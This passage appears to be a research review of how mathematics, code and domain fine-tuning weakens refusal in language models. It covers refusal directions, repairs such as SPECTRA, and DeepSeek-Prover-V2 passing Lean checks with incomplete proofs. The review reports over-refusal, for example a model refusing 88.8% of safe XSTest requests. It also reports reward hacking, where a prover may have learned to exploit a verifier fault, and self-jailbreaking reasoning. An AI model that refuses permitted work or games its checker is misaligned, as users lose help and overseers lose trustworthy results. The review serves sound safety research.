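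The rates for the starting models are less certain, at least for Qwen3. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, also ran StrongREJECT on Qwen3-0.6B and found that it gave harmful responses to 66% of the requests before any further training, whereas Yong and Bach's figure for the starting models is below 5%. Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, so the two teams may have used different settings. If so, part of the apparent effect of training rStar-Coder may come from letting the model reason. The s1.1 results do not have this problem, because Qwen2.5-Instruct has no separate reasoning mode.

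### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Cho and colleagues, who worked with Amazon, reached a more reassuring conclusion in November 2025. They compared the starting versions of six models with the versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, five on mathematics and one on code. They also tested two models trained by imitation, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B. They gave each model 1,418 harmful requests from five collections and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful.

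On average, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by almost 25 points. Cho and colleagues concluded that verifiable rewards maintain or improve safety, but their results for individual models are less reassuring. The table combines the five collections, weighting each by its number of requests.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
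|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
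| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics base model with no known safety training. The other four reinforcement-learning runs each raised the rate slightly, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The increase was probably real for the 32-billion-parameter model. Its rate on the largest collection (1,000 requests) rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of about four times the standard error of the difference.

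Cho and colleagues missed this because they tested statistically whether the average across all the models had gone up, and two large falls outweighed four small rises. Their data show that reinforcement learning did much less damage than imitation, but "maintains or improves" overstates the result for the models that refused requests before the training.

The falls for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may not involve refusal. The classifier ignores vague or very short answers, so a model that learned to answer everything in a terse mathematical style would score better without refusing anything. One of the paper's tables lists the second of these runs under Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but another lists it under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The published average fits only the Qwen2.5-Math-7B listing, so the other is probably an error. If the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct listing were correct, the rate would have risen from 14.5% to 39.4%.

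In the same data, the base model Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 26.0% of the requests, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model after continued pretraining on mathematics, gave them to 59.8%. This comparison is relevant to most open mathematics models. The rise of about 34 points is similar to the one after s1.1's imitation training and more than twice OpenThinker's. It is hard to call this a loss of refusal, though, because a base model can avoid giving a harmful answer simply by going off topic.

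### What the drift bound guarantees

Cho and colleagues' theorem on safety drift rests on a formula for an ideally trained model. For a given prompt, the probability of a line of response $r$ in that ideal model is

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{g/\beta}]}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(r)$ is the probability of response $r$ in the starting model, $g(r)$ is its chance of earning the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, also called the KL penalty. The formula raises the probability of responses that are likely to earn the reward and lowers the probability of the rest. The smaller $\beta$ is, the stronger this effect. The paper presents the covariance between safety and the weight $e^{g/\beta}$, divided by the average weight, as an upper limit on the change in safety, but its proof shows that the change equals this quantity.

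An invented example shows what the penalty does. Suppose that a model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time, and that a badly designed reward gives 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model's refusal rate is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times e^{1}} \approx 0.77$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the boost for complying is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the refusal rate falls to 0.04%. Cho and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones. At those settings, if the reward favored harmful answers, the penalty would not protect refusal in the ideal model.

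The reward protects the model's refusals, because a mathematics checker gives no points for any answer to a request for help with a crime. The refusal rate therefore stays at 90% for every value of $\beta$. Arithmetic problems also meet the theorem's condition that safety and success be independent, because almost every response to them is safe.

If a chemistry model is rewarded for proposing a working reaction and the target molecule is dangerous, the successful responses are harmful, so training would push the model directly towards giving them. A developer could avoid this by removing hazardous targets from the training problems or by rewarding the model for refusing them.

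Cho and colleagues also give a limit for cases where independence fails. The change in safety can be no larger than

$$\sqrt{\chi^2(p^* \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the ideal model's responses have moved from the starting model's. In the invented example with $\beta = 1$, this allows a change of up to 44 percentage points, while the actual change is 13. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 300 points. No rate can change by more than 100, so the limit has stopped saying anything.

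Some developers drop the penalty. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning recipe that sets the penalty to zero, which makes the theorem's formula undefined. That recipe rewards safe responses as well as correct mathematics, so it does not rely on the penalty for safety. A developer who removed the penalty and rewarded only correct mathematics would have neither the penalty nor a safety reward as protection.

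The theorem does not account for spillover between prompts in a real network, and that spillover could explain the small increases in Cho and colleagues' table. The researchers also stopped training early, so their models never reached the ideal the theorem describes. Stopping early may have protected refusal more than the penalty did.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies found that s1.1-32B had become much less safe than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after imitation training. Cho and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 44% of requests, while Yong and Bach found that it did so for at least 60%. Differences in scoring probably explain some of this gap, since Yong and Bach counted an answer as unsafe if it contained a single useful detail, while Cho and colleagues' classifier ignored vague answers.

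Model size does not explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Yong and Bach found high rates of unsafe answers in models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the rate slightly in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The disagreement is about whether reinforcement learning without imitation makes models unsafe. Yong and Bach list two models trained this way, Nemotron and UniReason, and report that both became unsafe. Nemotron is a poor test because Nvidia built it from a model that had already learned by imitation. Yong and Bach compared it with the original Qwen2.5-Instruct, so the imitation stage could have caused the change. UniReason is a better counterexample, but its starting model is listed only as "Qwen3", which comes in base and instruction-trained versions. The uncertainty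 about Qwen3's reasoning mode also applies to it.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also suggests that narrow reinforcement learning can weaken refusal. It compares two versions of a model that saw different text at the end of pretraining, with safety material included for one of them. After identical fine-tuning, the version with the safety material refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the other refused 89.5%. Reinforcement learning on a narrow task then eroded refusal, but the version with the safety material kept much more of it. The same pattern appeared on two tasks, one of them labeled GCD, presumably for finding greatest common divisors.

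That result could explain why similar training weakens refusal in one model but not in another. Two models can start with the same refusal rate and still differ in how much further training lowers it, so Cho and colleagues' findings for Qwen2.5 may not apply to a model with a different training history.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) supports the idea that the training method matters. It compares reasoning models with matched instruction-trained ones and finds that fine-tuning on reasoning traces preserves the original behavior less than reinforcement learning or distillation from a stronger model does. The changes went towards refusal as well as compliance. On short ethics questions, the fine-tuned models refused harmless prompts much more often than before.

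A simpler explanation for part of the contrast in Cho and colleagues' study is that their reinforcement learning hardly changed the instruction-trained models. Training that teaches a model very little mathematics is less likely to damage its other behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved four of 30 hard competition problems before reinforcement learning and five after it, while OpenThinker solved 18 and s1.1 solved 16.

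A fairer experiment would train two copies of the same instruction-trained model on the same problems, one by each method, until their mathematics scores were equal, and then compare their refusals. Imitation looks like the riskier method, but without such an experiment it is unclear how much of its damage comes from imitation itself and how much from larger changes to the model.

The amount of imitation data is a poor guide to how much a model's refusal weakens. Yong and Bach count about 114,000 training examples for OpenThinker and about 1,000 for s1.1, yet s1.1's refusal weakened far more. It would be useful to know whether OpenThinker's larger dataset included some examples of caution.

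### Adding safety data to reasoning training

Yong and Bach found that adding only 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning problems used for s1.1-7B prevented most of the harm when they trained the model again from its original starting point. The examples came from STAR-1, a collection in which a model reasons about a harmful request, recalls a relevant safety policy and declines.

The share of unsafe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and accuracy on mathematics and science questions did not fall. The same training reduced the rate for a Llama model from 81.7% to 8.1%. It protected less well against deliberate attacks. On a large set of jailbreak prompts, the rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7% for the Qwen model and from 94.1% to 24.6% for the Llama model. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered the Llama model's rate only to 21.4%, so more examples of the same simple kind would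 not have helped much.

About 37% of the retrained Qwen model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the reasoning, although the model went on to refuse. Its margin of safety is therefore smaller than the 4.9% figure suggests. Yong and Bach also did not report over-refusal for this model, and other work on safety data shows why that is a serious omission.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added safety training to models that had already been trained to reason. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write 15,000 refusals with reasoning, 10,000 for direct harmful requests and 5,000 for jailbreak prompts, then fine-tuned five smaller R1 models on them. The table shows the percentage of requests each model fully refused in XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar.

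| Model size | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Safe, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5 | 85.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
| 7B | 35.5 | 98.0 | 8.4 | 88.8 |
| 8B | 24.5 | 87.0 | 6.8 | 35.6 |
| 14B | 24.5 | 87.0 | 4.8 | 23.6 |
| 32B | 26.5 | 81.0 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on safe requests rose from 8.4% to 88.8%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the rise in such refusals as "slight". A model that refuses this often would be of little use for subjects that sound dangerous. Mathematics tests alone would have missed the problem, because the same model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 93.7% to 94.9%.

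This probably happened because every example in the safety data was a refusal. Lee and colleagues avoided this by including harmless requests with helpful answers. They also had each model write its own training data. For harmful requests, they used an added instruction to tell the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They recorded its reasoning and kept only the responses that a separate safety filter accepted. They then trained the model on these responses with the instruction removed.

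Training Qwen3-1.7B on self-written data cut its harmful responses from 52.7% to 28.7% on HarmBench and from 36.1% to 9.6% on StrongREJECT. Refusals of safe XSTest requests rose from 1.2% to 2.0%, and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 64.9% to 64.4%. Training the same model on short, direct refusals cut harmful responses on StrongREJECT further, to 5.8%, but the model then refused 61.6% of the safe requests. The self-written data gave the better balance, but the resulting model is still not very safe, since it answers more than a quarter of HarmBench's requests.

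There is also a theoretical case for mixing safety data into the main training. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves, within its model of fine-tuning, that including such data limits the loss of safety, and that the trade-off between safety and capability improves when the safety data and the domain data overlap. This would mean writing some of the harmful requests as calculations for a mathematics model, or using questions about molecules for a chemistry model, as FutureHouse did for ether0.

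### The missing experiments in chemistry and formal proof

No one seems to have published a test that compares how a chemistry model or a Lean prover responds to the same harmful requests before and after specialist training. The medical results are the closest to chemistry, but answering exam questions is quite different from designing molecules.

ether0 would be a good subject. Its instruction-trained starting model first imitated about 14 times as many reasoning examples as s1.1 did. If ether0 behaved like s1.1, it could have lost much of its tendency to refuse before reinforcement learning on chemistry even began. FutureHouse's remark that the model would help with unsafe chemistry before its safety stage is consistent with this, but it is also what one would expect if the original Mistral model rarely refused such requests. Anyone with the two sets of weights could compare the original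 with the released model, although only FutureHouse could separate the effect of chemistry training from that of the later safety stage.

Most Lean provers are trained from base models, so repeating the experiment on them would leave little refusal to measure. A researcher would have to fine-tune an instruction-trained model on Lean proofs instead. The result is hard to predict. Lean looks so unlike English conversation that the training might not change how the model behaves in English. But Lean is also highly mathematical, and mathematical formats were among the most damaging in earlier fine-tuning experiments.

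## What happens inside the model when refusal weakens

Specialist training could weaken refusal in two ways. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but answer anyway. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which has happened. A model that can still tell them apart may need only a small adjustment to restore refusal.

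### How researchers find a refusal direction

At each layer, a model's activations form a long list of numbers for every token, and each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations of 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They defined a refusal direction as the difference between the two averages:

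$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference between these averages is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1, so only the first number helps tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The calculation gives one candidate for each combination of layer and marker token, where the marker tokens are those between the user's request and the model's answer. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal in a small validation set.

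A difference in averages shows only a correlation, so the team also changed the activations while the models ran. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. The direction therefore helps to cause refusal in these models.

Researchers disagree about whether one direction fully accounts for refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists later studies that found a cone of many directions, several directions at right angles, or a more spread-out representation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) largely reconciles these views. It finds several distinct directions, but pushing a model along any of them has a similar effect on refusal and over-refusal. Pushing along one direction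 can therefore control refusal well even if that direction doesn't fully describe how the model represents it.

### Whether the model still recognises harm

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each original model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions.

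They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer. At each place they measured how far apart the two kinds of request were:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful} - \text{mean score on harmless}}{\text{spread of scores within the groups}}$$

The table shows the median share of the original separation that remained, where 1 means no change. "Weakened" covers the 84 versions in which compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

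| Measurement | End of request, weakened | End of request, kept | Before answer, weakened | Before answer, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe trained afresh on each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Even a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests still represented them differently from harmless ones at the end of the request. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which had not moved. Versions whose compliance had risen more had less separation at that point (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within a single model, the harmful requests it complied with had moved furthest.

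The probe was less accurate on requests from other sources, so part of its near-perfect score came from differences between the original collections. The length probe also lost much of its separation at the position before the answer, so fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. However, the loss for harmfulness followed refusal much more closely.

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. After 25 of 200 training steps, the separation before the answer had fallen by half, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This pattern would be expected if the internal change came first and caused the compliance, but a gradual change might also have to pass some threshold before it affects the model's answers.

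In Cao and colleagues' experiments, arithmetic training hardly changed refusal in seven of the eight models. In the eighth, OLMo-2-13B, it raised compliance by 23 to 35 points and left only about a fifth of the separation before the answer. These results conflict with an earlier experiment by Asif and Amiri, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused far less after arithmetic training. Asif and Amiri attribute that change to drift and distortion of the model's refusal directions. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the same model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests after arithmetic training. Cao and colleagues used only 1,600 training examples, so the amount or strength of training may explain the difference. They did not test reinforcement learning, which many mathematics models go through.

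### Reasoning models that change course late

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (October 2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it throughout the model's written reasoning. In models with poor safety records, such as those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning), the estimated likelihood of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models showed little or no drop.

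A high probe score during reasoning may partly reflect harmful subject matter rather than an upcoming refusal, because the probe's examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. If so, the result agrees well with Cao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness stays readable until just before the answer.

To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A small number of heads in the deeper layers strongly suppressed refusal. Switching off 3% of heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%, though the paper is unclear whether this means 3% of all heads or of the suppressing ones. Before the change, the rate was about 32% in two of the distilled models.

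This intervention is good evidence that the heads help to suppress refusal. It does not show that reasoning training created the suppression, because that would require the same measurements on the models before reasoning training. Yin and colleagues add that one activation can serve several purposes and that a network can compensate for a missing part, so switching off heads is an imperfect test. It is also a poor way to restore refusal, because switching off too many heads can make the model's text collapse.

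A more practical repair was to rank 40,000 safety examples by how far the refusal score fell before the answer, then train on the 700 with the largest drops. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered the rates further, to 2.5% and 1.0%. Choosing examples this way may matter less than it seems, since Yong and Bach prevented most of the harm in their own models with 50 safety examples.

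Yong and Bach's measurements suggest an earlier and more gradual change. By the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the activations in s1.1-7B already leaned strongly towards compliance, while those in the model it was trained from leaned away from it. Yong and Bach also tracked the model's reasoning about one harmful request sentence by sentence. As the model wrote excuses for the user, a measure of perceived harmfulness fell and the measure of compliance rose.

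They then raised perceived harmfulness again after such excuses, and refusals returned. The fall in perceived harmfulness therefore probably helps to cause the unsafe answers. This is compatible with the late drop that Yin and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things in mostly different models. A model could be inclined to comply from the start, become more so as it reasons, and still show a sharp change when the answer begins.

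The refusal direction seems to explain refusal less completely in reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found refusal directions in four open reasoning models, but erasing them raised harmful compliance less reliably than in ordinary chat models and also damaged general ability. The models' written reasoning also influenced whether they refused, so a repair that changes only one direction may miss part of the problem.

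### Switching off neurons tied to the specialty

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, tested the idea that a model's reasoning ability masks its safety behaviour. They scored each part of the network by the size of its weights and the strength of its inputs, then disabled the parts that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning problems but not in the top 30% for safety examples. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then gave clearly fewer harmful answers. Disabling a random 20% of neurons did not have this effect.

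The experiment supports the masking explanation but doesn't prove it. The random comparison rules out the possibility that any damage would make the models safer. But the targeted intervention deliberately avoided the neurons most important for safety, while the random one could disable them, so the difference in results may not be due only to reasoning. Disabling neurons that matter for reasoning may also have left the models less able to write a useful harmful answer.

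The same team used the disabled model to guide a repair called SafeReAct. They trained a small set of added weights to make the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble the disabled model's. On JailbreakBench, harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 45% to 1%, while its arithmetic score fell only from 92% to 91%. A medical model's harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, and its exam score fell from 77% to 74%. The reasoning models refused at most 4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

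The word "masked" suggests that a model once had the behaviour, but Li, Si and colleagues note that the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not start from safety-trained ones. Any hidden tendency to refuse probably came from DeepSeek-R1's examples or from the original pretraining text. SafeReAct might therefore help some specialists built from base models, if they learned a slight tendency to refuse during training. A prover fine-tuned only on Lean may have much less of that tendency to recover.

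In *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, Yan, Xu and He (2025) looked for neurons involved in both mathematics and safety. They compared the neurons most often activated by 300 arithmetic problems with those most often activated by 300 harmful requests. Every layer of Qwen3-4B had neurons in both groups, but 83% of the layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B had no such overlap. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It was somewhat safer, giving harmful answers to 7.4% of requests, compared with 10.8% for Qwen3-4B.

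Overlap could explain why mathematics training disturbs refusal, but the evidence that it does is weak. The two models differ in size as well as design, and two short lists of neurons are less likely to overlap in a model with more neurons. Yan and colleagues did not switch off the shared neurons, and they say such tests are still needed.

### Restoring refusal with SPECTRA

SPECTRA, which Chhabra and colleagues published in November 2026, restores refusal by editing a specialist's weights once, without any retraining. It starts with the refusal direction $r$ of the model from which the specialist came. It then runs harmful prompts through the specialist and finds the main directions of the resulting outputs. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an output that lies along those directions. For a weight matrix $W$, the update is

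$$W' = W + a\, r r^{\top} P W$$

where $a$ sets the strength. If the old output was $h$, the new one is

$$h' = h + a\,(r \cdot Ph)\, r$$

The edit therefore moves the output along the refusal direction by an amount that depends on how much of that direction is in the part $P$ keeps.

In two dimensions, let $r = (1, 0)$ and $a = 0.5$, and let $P$ project onto the line through $(0.8, 0.6)$. The output $(2, 1.5)$ lies on that line, so $P$ leaves it as it is. Its component along $r$ is 2, and adding half of that, 1, to the first coordinate gives the new output $(3, 1.5)$. The output $(-1.5, 2)$ is at right angles to the line, because $-1.5 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.6 = 0$, so $P$ maps it to zero and the output does not change.

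The edit amplifies a signal instead of adding a fixed push towards refusal, so it depends on harmful prompts still producing some signal in the right direction. In the same example, it would change $(-2, -1.5)$ to $(-3, -1.5)$, which is further from refusal.

Real models are less tidy than the example. Chhabra and colleagues used values of $a$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Their $P$ kept roughly half to three quarters of the available dimensions, so many harmless outputs would pass through it too. Much of the edit's selectivity comes from $r$. Just before the answer, the edit responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones when $r$ came from the starting model, but only slightly more strongly when $r$ came from the specialist.

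This explains why, in a simpler version without $P$, the starting model's direction cut the success rate of an automated attack on a medical model from 31% to 4%, while the medical model's own direction cut it only to 25%.

The team also measured where the refusal signal had weakened. At the layer they edited, it had lost about a quarter of its strength, but almost all of that loss came from a weaker signal arriving from earlier layers, not from the layer's own weights. SPECTRA therefore compensates for the damage but does not repair it. Its success shows that strengthening the signal is enough to restore refusals, but does not show which changes in training weakened the signal.

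The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the edit. The domain requests concern harm in the model's own field.

| Specialist model | Plain requests | Automated attack | Domain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
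| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Four of the five models already refused nearly all plain requests, so for them SPECTRA mainly strengthened refusal against attacks and requests in their own field. It restored refusal most clearly in the financial Gemma model. The legal and financial Llama models remained easy to attack, and the success rate of one other kind of attack on the financial Gemma model rose from 8% to 10%.

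The models lost little ability. Both medical models kept the same scores on two sets of medical questions. The largest loss on a general benchmark was 5 percentage points, for the financial Gemma model.

Needless refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. Adding the refusal direction to the activations without such a filter raised needless refusals by 94 points on average, which would make a model useless. But few ordinary instructions resemble harmful requests, so they are an easy test of over-refusal.

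The researchers also tuned $a$ separately for each model. A developer would have to do the same for a new specialist model, and a first attempt may give slightly worse results than those published.

### What this means for mathematics and chemistry models

Chhabra and colleagues did not test SPECTRA on mathematics or chemistry models. SPECTRA also needs a starting model that could refuse, which rules out most open mathematics models and provers because they are built from base models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* notes that the refusal mechanism is much weaker in base models, so there may be no useful direction to copy. A developer could try copying one from an instruction-trained model in the same family, but Chhabra and colleagues only tested specialists built from the model that supplied the direction. Adding safety examples to the training data is a better-tested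 option for these models.

ether0 is a more promising candidate because it came from an instruction-trained model. Even so, a refusal direction found with English requests may not respond to a dangerous molecule written in SMILES. SafeMol's training showed how narrow a repair can be, when refusals that Omni-Mol learned from text did not carry over to molecular graphs.

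## When a model satisfies the checker without doing the task

A specialist model that refuses every harmful request can still pass its automatic check without doing the task. In one well-documented case, some of the published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in April 2025, were incomplete, and a fault in the version of Lean its developers used had hidden this.

### How incomplete proofs counted as correct

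People working on a proof in Lean can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean warns them that the proof is incomplete. The command "apply?" searches Lean's library for a way to finish the current step. If it finds only partial suggestions, it lists them and fills the gap with "sorry".

DeepSeek tested its proofs in Lean 4.9.0, which was then about ten months old. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) reports that the developers seem to have relied on a tool that runs Lean and passes on its messages. They counted a proof as correct if it produced no errors and no warning about "sorry".

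The fault appeared when a proof combined "apply?" with a particular type error. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and some functions, such as Cardinal.toNat, which converts the size of a set into an ordinary number, could leave a level undetermined. In Lean 4.9.0, "apply?" inserted its "sorry" without recording an error, and this suppressed later errors and warnings. Lean then reached the universe error and stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel. The developers' tool received no error or warning, so it accepted a proof that the kernel had never checked.

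Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that their 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that their 671-billion-parameter model had not, raising their total from 49 to 62. They noticed that the smaller model often used Cardinal.toNat and at first mistook this for a skill, suggesting that it helped the model with problems about the sizes of finite sets.

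On April 30, Jiang (2025) started a discussion of the results, titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on the Lean community's chat site. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used "apply?" and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Within hours, others rechecked the two proofs and found them incomplete. One member rechecked DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and at first reported no problems, because the warning was missing there too. By May 2, Thomas Zhu had worked out how the two conditions interacted.

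### How many results it affected

The community found three false proofs, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. Only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had released used "apply?". A volunteer ran all of them through SafeVerify, the program Mistral later used for Leanstral, and SafeVerify rejected only that one.

George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran the large model's 49 proofs through SafeVerify, and all of them passed. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Launches Prover-V2 Open-Source LLM for Formal Math Proofs* quotes Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI as writing that the Lean discussion suggested "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense". This early criticism was fair for the two examples in the appendix, which came from the small model, but not for the large model's 49 proofs.

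It is less clear how many of the small model's 13 extra solutions were false. According to Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in its revised paper that the small model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, and says that the large model's outputs do not show the pattern. But DeepSeek also removed the false miniF2F proof from its published solutions and lowered one of the large model's scores from 18 out of 18 to 17. As a member of the thread noted, this suggests that the large model had written that proof.

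### Whether the model learned the trick

Zhu first thought the combination was a coincidence, then decided that the small model had discovered and exploited the fault, because it used Cardinal.toNat for no apparent mathematical reason. DeepSeek's training could have taught it this in two ways. The developers repeatedly collected proofs that Lean had accepted and fine-tuned on them, so one lucky false proof could become a training example. They also used GRPO, with 32 attempts at each theorem and a reward of 1 for every accepted proof. If one attempt passed because of the fault and the other 31 failed, its advantage would be

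$$A = \frac{1 - \frac{1}{32}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{32} \times \frac{31}{32}}} = \sqrt{31} \approx 5.6$$

When half the attempts at a theorem succeed, a correct proof has an advantage of only 1. This kind of training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on problems the model can't otherwise solve.

The evidence that the model learned to exploit the fault is not conclusive. Jason Rute, who wrote the summary of the fault, was surprised that the model didn't use "apply?" more, since it could "prove" anything with the right type error. Another member suggested that training had stopped before the model could come to rely on it.

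### Tools that recheck proofs

Rute listed checks that DeepSeek could have run and said whether each would have caught the fault. SafeVerify was not on the list, but the volunteer's run shows that it would have caught the fault.

| Check | What it does | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | Looks for errors and warnings | No |
| "#print axioms" | Lists the assumptions behind a theorem | Yes, by reporting that the theorem did not exist |
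| lean4checker | Runs stored proofs through the kernel again | Not alone, because Lean had not stored the theorem |
| Rob Lewis's autograder | Compares a submission with a reference statement | Yes |
| SafeVerify | Reruns the kernel, checks assumptions and compares statements | Yes |

SafeVerify compares a file containing the intended theorem with a file containing the model's proof, so it can also catch a proof that changes the meaning of the theorem. A member of the thread redefined the square-root symbol so that Lean accepted a proof that the square root of 2 is 2. SafeVerify rejected the file because its theorem no longer matched the original.

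A newer tool from the Lean community, comparator, allows only a conservative set of assumptions. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) recommend it but warn that it does not cover every problem of this kind. They also advise developers to use the strictest checks during training. This slows training, but a check run only at the end can't undo what a model has already learned from false rewards.

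### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof can pass every one of these checks and still be useless. Suppose a bank wants to prove that a withdrawal can never leave an account overdrawn, and someone writes this in Lean:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero upwards. Lean's subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 30 − 50 is 0. The theorem is therefore true for a withdrawal of any size, and the kernel accepts the one-line proof, but the proof doesn't show whether a withdrawal would overdraw the account.

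If the author had used integers, which include negative numbers, 30 − 50 would be −20, so the statement would be false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A true version would have to assume that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance, and the bank would then have to show that its software enforces this limit.

Two errors in PutnamBench affected DeepSeek's headline score more than the fault in Lean did. While checking the 49 proofs, Tsoukalas found that two of the Lean statements were much easier than the original problems. DeepSeek tried the corrected versions, and its score fell to 47 out of 657.

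Such errors are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. They got 4,833 warnings, including 796 about subtraction like the bank's. They proved that 398 of the warnings were real defects. The same problem can appear in several versions and trigger several warnings, so these numbers are not error rates. Half of the 398 were unproved assumptions in ProverBench, a benchmark DeepSeek published with its prover.

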